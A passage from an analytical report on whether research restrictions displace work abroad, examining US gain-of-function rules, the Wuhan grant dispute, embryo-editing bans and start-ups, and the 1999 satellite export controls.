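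Stricter rules don't necessarily shrink a field if funding is plentiful. The review article *Pathogen Security* describes a study by Dias and colleagues of research on anthrax and Ebola before and after US security rules tightened around 2002. Funding and the number of papers both rose, but the number of papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. It also fell from 26 to 17 for an unregulated bacterium, so the rules were probably not the only cause.

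Without a displacement study, foreign laboratories may have taken on some of the paused work unnoticed. A group in another country could have started an experiment that an American group would otherwise have done, and nobody would have had a reason to record the connection. Scientists moving abroad would be harder to miss, because the field has only about a dozen laboratories. Virologists who oppose the restrictions would have good reason to publicise a departure, but the accounts above contain no named example. Sutton told his wife during the pause that it might be time to leave academic research, but he went on to open his Penn State laboratory in 2017.

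### American money in Wuhan

The fiercest dispute about the pause concerns research that was already abroad. NIH funded a project called "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence" through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York. EcoHealth used part of the grant to pay the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do some of the work, an arrangement called a subaward. EcoHealth remained answerable to NIH, so NIH's conditions reached Wuhan through EcoHealth.

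Some of the Wuhan work combined parts of different bat coronaviruses to learn which might be able to infect people. NIH concluded that the pause did not cover this work, but added a condition to the grant as a precaution. If any of the combined viruses grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original, the institute had to stop and NIH had to be told the result. When NIH renewed the grant, it decided that the 2017 framework did not apply either, and kept the condition.

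Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, argued about these decisions at a Senate hearing in July 2021. Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Fauci denied it. Epstein thinks they disagreed because they defined the term differently. Paul meant research that made a virus more dangerous, and Epstein thinks the Wuhan work did that. Fauci meant research that required review under the 2017 framework, and NIH had decided that the Wuhan work didn't need it. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make that decision because the rules required so much judgement, but accepts that others may disagree with the decision.

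None of this settles the origin of Covid-19. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too genetically different from the pandemic virus to have produced it, but that does not address other work at the institute. Epstein wrote in 2025 that there was still no definitive evidence for either a laboratory origin or natural spread from animals.

The Wuhan grant is also weak evidence that the pause drove research to China. NIH did not think the pause covered the work, so nobody needed to move it abroad to avoid the pause. If NIH had decided otherwise, it could have withheld the money, as it did from Fouchier. *The Need for Modernization of Biosecurity in the Post-COVID World* raises the harder question of when the United States should support such research in countries with less stringent biosafety rules.

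Withdrawing American money can also shrink research abroad. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development cancelled a $125 million programme to collect animal viruses on several continents, after two Republican senators demanded that it end. The programme included no gain-of-function experiments. Pablo Tsukayama, a microbiologist in Peru, had to dismiss four scientists and shelve plans to buy safety equipment. A funding limit with these effects would have a negative displacement rate.

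### From review to a ban

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". Two days later NIH stopped accepting funding applications for such work, as it announced in an *Implementation Update* (2025). In June a second *Implementation Update* (2025) ended support for covered projects in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended all other covered projects. The order applied to any infectious agent or toxin, and NIH refused to consider exceptions.

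The suspensions affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. That is nearly twice as many projects as the 2014 pause affected. Critics found the choice odd because tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

The order called for a lasting policy within 120 days, but the government took almost 15 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). The policy bars federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as a more transmissible pathogen, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that might produce one of these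 outcomes need clearance from a new independent review body.

Under the 2017 framework, reviewers could approve the creation of a dangerous pathogen if the benefits justified it. The new body's main task is to ensure that projects don't create one. Purely computational research can still be funded unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, but the White House science office will convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

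The policy also restricts "international research of concern". Federal agencies may not fund any life science research in a country of concern, even on a harmless subject, or research done elsewhere abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. Huxiu reports that the ban covers researchers in China. In other countries with inadequate oversight, agencies may fund research that could threaten health or security only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work. An American virologist therefore can't use a federal grant to pay a foreign partner for the banned steps. A foreign laboratory can still do them with its own money, and the administration can only encourage a worldwide halt.

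Privately funded research in the United States also remains legal under the policy. Its drafters concede in a footnote that stopping all such work by American organisations would require further legislation. CRS's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* cites bills as examples of a ban or independent review, but these may not stop privately funded work, since the proposed ban covers only federally funded research. For now, any institution that receives federal life science money must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research funded by others and report it each year to its main federal funder. Institutions without federal money are only strongly encouraged to adopt similar safeguards, and warned that refusing could affect their eligibility later.

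The penalties may stop some of this legal research anyway. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules, including the duty to report, can lose current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for new life science funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation may count against the whole institution. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work is not covered. A large university would lose far more from a five-year exclusion than it could gain from one privately funded virology project, so cautious administrators may refuse to host such a project.

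The government argues that the benefits of some experiments can't justify the risks, wherever the work is done. NIH's current director, Jay Bhattacharya, included "international research lacking appropriate oversight" among these, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Officials wanted rules based on an experiment's likely consequences instead of a fixed list of pathogens, since a list can omit a dangerous one.

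ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, objects that the definitions are broad, that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work is unclear, and that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said he would rather invest in safer facilities and training. He did welcome the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards. The complaint about vagueness is hard to dismiss as self-interest, because the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has called for stricter controls for years, shares it. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive."

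The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Another passage in the policy allows departments 180 days for guidance, which would run to mid-January 2027. NIH confirmed in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects stay on hold until its own requirements are in place, so some scientists may have been waiting since June 2025.

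These scientists have more reason to look abroad than their predecessors did in 2014. They can't apply for an exemption from the suspension, and if the review body decides that their work is dangerous, the funding ban has no end date. The new rules also affect more projects, which would make any displacement easier to measure. But a laboratory that began suspended work abroad in late 2025 might only now be publishing its first results.

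## Have bans on editing human embryos pushed the work to other countries?

The American rules on stem cells and pathogens withheld public money but left the research legal. Many countries are stricter about germline editing, which means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. Most prohibit it outright when a child would result. Private funding doesn't make a prohibited project legal, so one might expect these bans to push more people abroad than funding limits do.

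### What the laws forbid

Scientists can edit a human embryo for research without starting a pregnancy. They alter the embryo, usually with CRISPR, a tool that cuts or rewrites DNA at a chosen spot, then study it for some days before destroying it. To start a pregnancy, a doctor would have to place the edited embryo in a womb. Fertility clinics routinely transfer embryos this way, but a child born from an edited embryo would carry the change and could pass it on.

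Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. Of those 96, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo (five of them with exceptions), and none explicitly allowed it. Far fewer prohibited laboratory editing. The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, summarized the survey in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*, which lists 23 countries that prohibited laboratory editing, 11 that permitted it, 56 with no policy and six with unclear policies.

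The United States indirectly bans pregnancies from edited embryos. A clinical trial there needs an application in effect with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a provision, called a rider, to the annual spending law that bars the FDA from using its funds to accept applications involving embryos with a heritable genetic modification, so no such trial can get permission. The ban lapses if Congress fails to renew it. Editing embryos in the laboratory is legal in most states, though the Dickey–Wicker Amendment bars federal funding for it.

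Europe has the closest thing to an international ban. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on biomedicine drawn up by the Council of Europe, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. About 30 European states have ratified it. Britain, Germany and Russia never signed, and the United States and China are not parties either. Countries outside the treaty can still have strict rules. Germany's Embryo Protection Act makes altering human germline cells a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

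Britain lets scientists edit human embryos for research, but clinics may not use embryos with altered DNA to start a pregnancy. Parliament made one exception in 2015, for a technique that prevents mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator must approve each research project, and it first licensed CRISPR editing of embryos in 2016. Scientists must destroy the embryos within 14 days.

China had rules on embryo editing, although it is often described as permissive. From 2003 its health ministry banned fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, while research guidelines allowed laboratory work on embryos for up to 14 days. But these were ministry rules with light penalties, and the criminal code had no offence that specifically covered embryo editing.

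### He Jiankui in Shenzhen

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019. These three are still the only children known to have been born from edited embryos.

He Jiankui can't have left America to escape its rules on using CRISPR in embryos, although he later did in China what the FDA would never have approved. He is a Chinese citizen who took a doctorate at Rice University in Houston, did further research at Stanford, and went home in 2012 to a post at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Nobody published an edit of human cells with CRISPR until January 2013. In 2018 his laboratory, business interests and volunteers were all in China. The volunteers were couples in which the man had HIV, and Chinese rules made it hard for such couples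 to get ordinary fertility treatment.

The work was not allowed in China either. A Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and two collaborators had forged ethics papers, which they would hardly have needed if the experiment had been legal. Weak supervision probably helped him, but a foreign scientist would find it harder to rely on than a looser law, since supervision tightens once the authorities take an interest.

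Several American scientists knew something about the project before the announcement. Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor at Rice, was listed as an author on the unpublished paper about the twins, though Deem's lawyers denied that he had done any human research on it. At Stanford, Matthew Porteus and the ethicist William Hurlbut had both heard of He Jiankui's plans and said they had urged him not to go ahead. He Jiankui emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy, and Mello objected. None of them spoke out publicly, and it was not obvious whom they should have told. A World Health Organization committee later recommended a confidential channel for reporting such work.

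In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for illegal medical practice. His two collaborators received shorter sentences. Since March 2021 China's criminal code has made implanting an edited human embryo a specific offence, punishable by up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. China now prohibits the practice more directly than the United States does.

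He has since been trying to return to the field. According to the blog post *Cathy Tie, He Jiankui's ex-wife, starts 'Manhattan Project' to make CRISPR babies* (2025), someone was funding him to run an independent laboratory in Texas. If so, his work has moved towards the United States, where privately funded laboratory research on embryos is legal.

Denis Rebrikov, a Russian scientist who wanted to repeat the experiment (Nerlich and Rosemann, 2019), also stayed in his own country. He planned to work in Moscow under Russian rules that were then unclear. The Russian health ministry called clinical use premature, and no birth has been reported.

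### An embryo made in New York and transferred in Mexico

The clearest case of arbitrage involves mitochondrial replacement, a different technique from embryo editing. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. If that DNA is faulty, the child can be born with a fatal disease. To prevent this, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nuclear DNA removed. The procedure doesn't edit any genes, but the FDA counts the resulting embryo as genetically modified, and a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children.

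John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple. The mother carried the genes for Leigh syndrome, a fatal neurological disorder, and had miscarried several times. Zhang's team collected her eggs, then made, tested and froze the embryo in New York. They shipped it to his clinic in Mexico and transferred it to the mother there, and the couple had a boy.

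According to Gizmodo, Zhang split the work this way because the United States barred the transfer and Mexico had rules that interfered with making the embryo. The team avoided both countries' restrictions with almost no relocation, since the laboratory and its staff stayed in New York.

The budget rider can't explain the Mexican trip, though people often blame it. The boy was born in April 2016, so the transfer must have taken place in the summer of 2015, some months before the rider took effect. Zhang was avoiding the FDA's approval process. The agency had told clinics since 2001 that they needed its permission for techniques of this kind, and getting it would have been slow and uncertain. In this one case, a demanding approval process was apparently enough to move the work abroad without an outright ban.

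Zhang approached the FDA only after the birth, asking in April 2016 for a meeting about a clinical trial. He promised not to use the technique again in the United States to support procedures abroad until he had permission. By then the rider was in force, and the FDA refused the meeting. His company, Darwin Life, advertised the technique anyway, for infertility as well as disease. Gizmodo reported that Zhang expected it to cost as much as $100,000, with the eggs prepared in the United States and the embryos implanted elsewhere.

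The FDA (2017) responded on 4 August 2017 with a letter telling Zhang that the agency regulated the embryo as a drug and a biological product, that nobody could legally do such a trial in the United States, and that the shipment to Mexico had met none of the exemptions for exporting an unapproved product. The FDA asked him to explain in writing how he would prevent another violation, but announced no fine or prosecution. The letter still closed the particular route he had used, because the FDA had jurisdiction over the American half of the work.

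Britain had chosen to license the same kind of treatment. Under the 2015 exception, a clinic needs a licence and the regulator's approval for each patient. The regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and in July 2025 the team there reported eight children born to seven women. The faulty mitochondrial DNA was undetectable in some children and at low levels in the others. Doctors are following their development. Zhang's patient had a boy years earlier, but much less is known about how he has fared. A scientist's blog post, *FDA chides US doc who genetically modified human embryo*, says the parents seem to have declined to let him take part in further research.

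The comparison suggests that licensing allows better oversight than a ban, but it is weaker evidence that licensing stops people travelling. Britain permits the technique only for serious mitochondrial disease, while clinics in Ukraine and Greece have used versions of it to treat infertility. Couples who wanted it for infertility would have had reason to leave Britain as well as the United States. Nobody seems to have counted how many went abroad.

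### Four companies and the places they considered

Four American companies have formed to pursue embryo editing. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder announced the company on LinkedIn in 2024, and the other three followed in 2025 and 2026.

| Company | Reported money | Foreign places linked to it | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive, San Francisco | $30 million | United Arab Emirates | Recruited advisers; no published results reported |
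| Bootstrap Bio, California | Sought investors in 2025, then ran out | Próspera, Honduras | Some laboratory work; stopped in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics, New York | Returned investors' capital | Cayman Islands | Announced advisers; closed after about four months |
| Origin Genomics, New York | Undisclosed | None; says it will stay in the US | Tests on cells |

Preventive is the best funded. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* lists its backers as Brian Armstrong, who heads the cryptocurrency company Coinbase; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; and Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was looking at other jurisdictions for its research. One of the reporters, Katherine Long, told KQED that the United Arab Emirates was a possibility because embryo editing was legal there. That may be too strong if it includes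 pregnancies, since in 2020 Baylis and colleagues found no country that explicitly allowed a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

The Journal also reported that Preventive's executives had privately said a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part (opening of the article, republished by the Center for Genetics and Society). In public the company describes a research programme. Its co-founder Lucas Harrington wrote that showing the technique to be unsafe would be "equally valuable" (post quoted by MIT Technology Review, reproduced by cybertechmag, 2025). That doesn't contradict the reports about the Emirates, because a company could do honest safety research and also look for a country where it could use the results.

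Bootstrap Bio's co-founder Chase Denecke suggested in a podcast that the company might run gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a Honduran economic zone with loose regulation of clinical studies, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Those trials wouldn't have produced an edited pregnancy. Denecke told WIRED that the company had promising laboratory results but could not find enough investors to continue.

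Cathy Tie, co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do embryo-editing work "in the light". Her business partner, Eriona Hysolli, later objected to a separately governed company of the same name in the Cayman Islands, saying it undermined the promised openness. Tie said Hysolli had known about it from the start. Nothing in WIRED's account suggests that anyone did experiments in the Caymans, and a company can easily register there without moving its laboratory.

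Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which said at its launch in March 2026 that it would operate only in the United States and was focused solely on research. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that by September the company was testing its technology on cells in New York. It also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if federal or state law changes. Critics at the Center for Genetics and Society say in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, as a way around the federal bar. If that worked, moving to another state might replace moving abroad, as California's funding did for some stem cell scientists. But it would be a less reliable way around federal restrictions, because a state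 can replace federal money more easily than it can lift a federal prohibition.

Three of the four companies had some reported link to a jurisdiction with looser rules, but none is known to have edited an embryo there. Two of the companies closed because of money and a quarrel between founders, before the law could have had much effect.

### Why the laboratories have mostly stayed

The research that would make such a business possible continues in New York and Cambridge. Zimmer (2026) reported in the New York Times in June that Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University had edited early human embryos with unprecedented accuracy. The group used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients, will support the next stage. The same month, the University of Cambridge (2026) announced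 a base-editing study of a gene that human embryos need to develop. The medical charity Wellcome was the main funder, and Britain's Medical Research Council also contributed. The law allows both groups to do this research as long as it doesn't lead to a pregnancy, so they don't need to move abroad.

Few people could use a foreign clinic to edit embryos yet, because editing often changes only some of an embryo's cells, a condition called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and those may look normal when the rest do not. Egli said the unpredictable outcomes were preventing useful clinical application, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026). Some embryos also stopped developing when they contained high levels of the molecules that carry the instructions for making the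 editor.

People close to the field disagree about how long these problems will last. Max Berry, a co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought clinical use was three to five years away. The gene-therapy societies expected the necessary safety research to take much more than a decade. Berry's 24 months are not quite over, but the Columbia results make his estimate look optimistic if the goal is a healthy child.

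Patent holders add another barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses base editing and a related method called prime editing, told Undark that its written CRISPR licences prohibit any germline use in people. A company that moved abroad to escape the FDA might still need a licence from the Broad, unless it chose a country where the patents don't apply.

### A moratorium or a licence

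On 27 May 2025, three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call that November, when the start-ups were in the news. BioNews points out that the statement has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures.

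*Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for waiting because there is little medical need, safety is unproven, and questions of ethics and governance are unsettled. Most couples who risk passing on a disease don't need editing because they can already have several embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing offers something new only when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark, estimated that such cases account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. The need is greater in sub-Saharan Africa, where perhaps thousands of couples would pass sickle cell mutations to all their children.

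Such small numbers also suggest that few American patients with a strong medical reason would go abroad because of a ban. Demand for enhancement could be much larger. Berry argued in Berkeley that enhancement was the only real use for the technique, since embryo testing already deals with most disease. If he is right about what customers want, the people most likely to go abroad are those a medical licensing system would also turn away.

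A moratorium would add little in the many countries that already forbid pregnancies from edited embryos, but elsewhere it could prompt governments to legislate before a company arrives. The Center for Genetics and Society argues in *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* that the near-consensus among existing policies makes a global agreement plausible. The hard part would be persuading a state that expects to gain an industry by staying out.

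The opposing argument is that a ban removes the work from the regulators best able to supervise it. Hysolli, for example, wants the United States to lead the field. The history of mitochondrial replacement gives this view some support. In February 2016 an expert panel commissioned by the FDA recommended allowing trials under certain conditions (Brennan 2016, *Expert Committee*). The agency could not follow the advice because Congress had passed the rider two months earlier. American families then had no licensed way to get the treatment at home, while Newcastle was preparing to offer it.

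There is no confirmed case of a ban driving the editing of embryo genes abroad, but there is one good example from a related technique. Zhang's embryo is the only documented case here in which someone moved a step across a border to avoid a stricter rule and a child was born as a result. He Jiankui broke the rules of the country where he already worked, Rebrikov stayed in Russia, and the start-ups have produced only plans.

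The United States has probably lost very few edited-embryo pregnancies to other countries so far, because responsible clinics would not have attempted them yet. Ben Hurlbut, an expert in science and technology studies at Arizona State University, told Undark that the rider had "held a line" while people debated the technology. It may have done, but mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the intended edit, was also a reason for clinics to wait. A safe method would put the law under far more pressure than it has faced, so the record so far is less reassuring for supporters of a ban than it might seem.

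There may also be unreported cases. He Jiankui kept the pregnancies secret until after the twins were born, and a reporter exposed the project by finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. A private clinic that didn't want scientific credit would have no reason to register its work. But it would have to find customers, and Zhang's later business drew the FDA's attention by advertising.

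## Did the 1999 export controls drive the satellite industry out of the United States?

The satellite controls were aimed at exports, unlike the rules on stem cells, pathogens and embryos. From March 1999, American companies needed permission under the arms-export rules to sell a commercial satellite abroad, or even to discuss one in detail with a foreign customer. American manufacturers lost foreign orders, but very few of the manufacturers moved abroad. Critics said the controls drove business to Europe, and the case became a standard example of export controls backfiring, although the size of the loss is far less certain than the usual figures suggest.

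### How satellites became munitions again

From 1976 the State Department licensed satellite exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military goods. According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, the United States was the only country that treated communications satellites as munitions. The government moved some of them to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 1992, and in March 1996 President Bill Clinton ordered that the rest be moved too.

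By then two Chinese rockets had failed with American satellites on board, one built by Hughes in January 1995 and one built by Loral in February 1996. Insurers wanted an explanation, so engineers from the two companies helped with the investigations. Commerce officials thought an existing licence allowed the companies to share the results with China. A congressional review concluded the companies had needed State Department licences, because the advice concerned the rockets and might help China build better missiles. Loral settled the charges in 2002 for $20 million, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes, settled in 2003 for $32 million.

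In 1998 Congress voted to return commercial satellites and all their components to the munitions list, with effect from 15 March 1999. Advice about Chinese rockets had prompted the law, but the law covered satellites, and it applied to sales to Canada as well as to China.

### What an ordinary sale required

Before an American manufacturer could bid to build a satellite for a Canadian operator, it needed a technical assistance agreement, the State Department's permission to share technical information with foreigners. The manufacturer could not begin technical discussions until the agreement was approved. In the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), companies reported that the average wait had risen from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006. A European manufacturer offering a satellite without American parts did not need this permission.

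The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* explains that after winning a contract, the manufacturer still needed approval to give technical data to the insurers, most of them in London, to ship the satellite to a foreign launch site, and to help the ground operators fly it. The Defense Department could insist on monitoring meetings, and companies complained that they had to give 45 days' notice of meetings overseas.

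Congress had 30 days to approve or reject the most expensive sales once it received them, but officials often held a sale back from Congress for months until they had settled every question about its licence. One company said that Congress would not consider a sale without a contract, while some foreign customers would not award a contract until Congress had approved the sale.

The government rarely refused export applications. Companies in the 2007 study reported 67 denials over four years, about 1% of their applications. The main problem for customers was delay, and close allies went through the same process as everyone else.

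### The evidence that customers left

The 2007 study is the usual source for the claim that the controls backfired. The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to 274 companies and business units, and 202 replied. They estimated that problems with ITAR licences had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or about $588 million a year. According to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020), this was about 1% of the industry's total revenue but 17% of its foreign sales. The Air Force Research Laboratory also reported that the US share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing had fallen from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005.

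Orders shifted sooner than revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* describes an industry study of geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator. Orders announced by Californian manufacturers, who included four of the world's six largest, fell from 16 in 1998 to 13 in 2000, while European manufacturers' orders rose from 6 to 16. The State Department blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation.

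Some customers cited the controls as a reason to buy foreign satellites. The Space Review reports that Arabsat chose the European manufacturer Astrium over its usual American supplier in 2003, mainly because it feared that licensing would delay delivery. Telesat Canada also turned to Astrium to avoid the paperwork. The head of Intelsat, a satellite operator based in the United States, said he was prepared to pay slightly more for a foreign satellite because American bidders had so much trouble giving him basic information. Executives estimated that American companies had declined to bid on three to six contracts outside China since 1999.

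The same thing happened with parts. *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002), a report by a commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a European satellite builder that needed $50 million worth of electronic modules. An American company waited so long for a licence to bid that the builder bought from European and Japanese suppliers instead.

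European companies made avoiding the controls a selling point. In 2002 Alcatel Space of France, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, meaning one with no parts that needed an American arms-export licence. A customer could launch it on a Chinese rocket without US government approval. In the 2007 study, American companies said that the European Space Agency had instructed European firms to find non-American suppliers and had paid to develop competing parts.

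Alcatel's market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, and The Space Review calls it the greatest beneficiary of American policy for that reason. But Alcatel did not launch an ITAR-free satellite on a Chinese rocket until April 2005. Unless market share was measured by orders, it doubled before the ITAR-free satellites could have contributed.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, claimed that the controls cost satellite manufacturers $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is nearly $2 billion a year, more than three times what companies themselves reported in the 2007 survey. The Space Review gave a range of $2.5 billion to $6 billion for roughly the first seven years, which is consistent with the survey.

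### Why the starting figure varies from 63% to 84%

Accounts of the decline differ on when it began, mainly because some people counted money and others counted satellites.

| What the share measures | Before the controls | After the controls | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) | 22 |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) | 19 |
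| Commercial communications satellites launched, geostationary type only | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) | 10 |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing, as given by The Space Review | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (by about 2005) | 33 |

(The first three rows come from the Air Force Research Laboratory's study.)

The launch counts give a small satellite in low orbit the same weight as a geostationary one costing hundreds of millions of dollars. In the late 1990s two American operators, Iridium and Globalstar, launched large groups of small satellites, most of them made in the United States, which raised the American share to 84%. The share would have fallen once they finished, whatever the export rules. Excluding low-orbit satellites reduces the decline from 19 points to 10, and this is probably the fairest of these comparisons for commercial competition. The Space Review's 83% is probably also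 a count of satellites, since it is so close to the 84%.

Published figures for the American share disagree even for a single year, 2000. The industry study in the Los Angeles Times put it at 45%. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* says about 50% of orders, and Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) gives 61%, citing the Satellite Industry Association. Part of the gap may arise because a new rule affects orders sooner than revenue.

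### Hoffner's reply

Hoffner, writing for CSIS, argues that people have exaggerated the effect of ITAR-free satellites. Manufacturers' revenue appears in the statistics in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996–1998 therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when American companies dominated the market even though the State Department still controlled most exports under ITAR.

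This is a good objection to treating 1996–1998 as evidence of what happens under looser rules. It explains less of the later decline, because most satellites launched in 2002–2005 would have been ordered after the law changed or shortly before. The CSIS commission had suggested that restrictions worked while the United States had a near monopoly on advanced satellites, but became harmful once customers could buy good ones elsewhere. That would explain both periods.

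The delay between order and launch also weakens one of the commission's statistics. The commission reported that imports rose from 19% of the spacecraft and parts used in the United States in 1998 to 49% in 1999. Most satellites delivered in 1999 must have been ordered before the new rules began that March, so something else probably caused much of that increase.

Hoffner also points out that the telecommunications crash came at the same time. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled a planned network. But in the figures that the Air Force Research Laboratory used, world revenue from satellite manufacturing was about $10 billion a year both in 1996–1998 and in 2002–2006. American revenue fell from an average of $6.6 billion to $4.2 billion, while everyone else's rose from about $3.9 billion to about $5.9 billion. The crash can explain this shift only if it hurt American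 manufacturers much more than others. It may have, since the failed networks had been such large customers of theirs.

Dividing the foreign gain by the American loss gives a misleading displacement rate of more than 80%, because it includes the effects of the crash, the end of the low-orbit boom and European industrial policy. The $588 million a year that companies said they had lost to the controls is only about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing revenue. The two figures don't cover quite the same products, and the survey left out business that companies never pursued, but the difference is large enough to suggest that other causes mattered a great deal.

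Nearly all the satellite orders that American companies lost because of the controls probably went to foreign manufacturers, since an operator that gave up on an American satellite usually still needed one. When a stem cell experiment lost its grant, there was no customer to take the work elsewhere.

The strongest evidence against permanent decline is that the American share of revenue recovered. Hoffner shows it returning towards its earlier level by 2009 and reaching 69% in 2013, higher than before the controls, which were still in force. This measure has included government satellites, so a few expensive American military launches could raise the share without any foreign customers coming back. However, other figures suggest that foreign sales grew. Slides by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014), the Commerce Department office that handles export licences, show American space organisations'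 sales outside the country rising from $4.6 billion in 2009 to $6.8 billion in 2012. These figures cover far more than satellites, but they are hard to reconcile with an industry shut out of foreign markets.

Thales had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013, after a State Department investigation found that the most profitable model, the Spacebus 4000, contained American parts from suppliers who had failed to get the necessary licences. European engineers evidently found it harder to do without American parts than the advertising implied. The controls had also failed to stop the suppliers from exporting those parts without licences.

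Hoffner's argument is strongest for complete satellites. Smaller products such as star trackers, which a spacecraft uses to find which way it is pointing, could be ITAR-free even if the whole satellite wasn't. American organisations still complained about such products in 2012 and 2013, and named competitors in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel.

### What American companies did

Those complaints come from the best evidence on relocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014). It draws on a compulsory survey with 3,780 responses from companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government agencies. Of these respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products or services between 2009 and 2012. They could select any of eight listed harmful effects. Hoffner reproduces the results for seven, six of which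 appear below.

| Reported effect of export controls | Share of the 995 users |
|---|---|
| Respondent avoided exporting products covered by ITAR | 25.7% |
| Foreign organisations designed out or avoided American products | 22.5% |
| Foreign organisations offered ITAR-free products | 19.7% |
| Respondent changed its spending on research and development | 10.1% |
| Respondent abandoned or changed a line of business | 8.3% |
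| Respondent moved production or research abroad | 1.9% |

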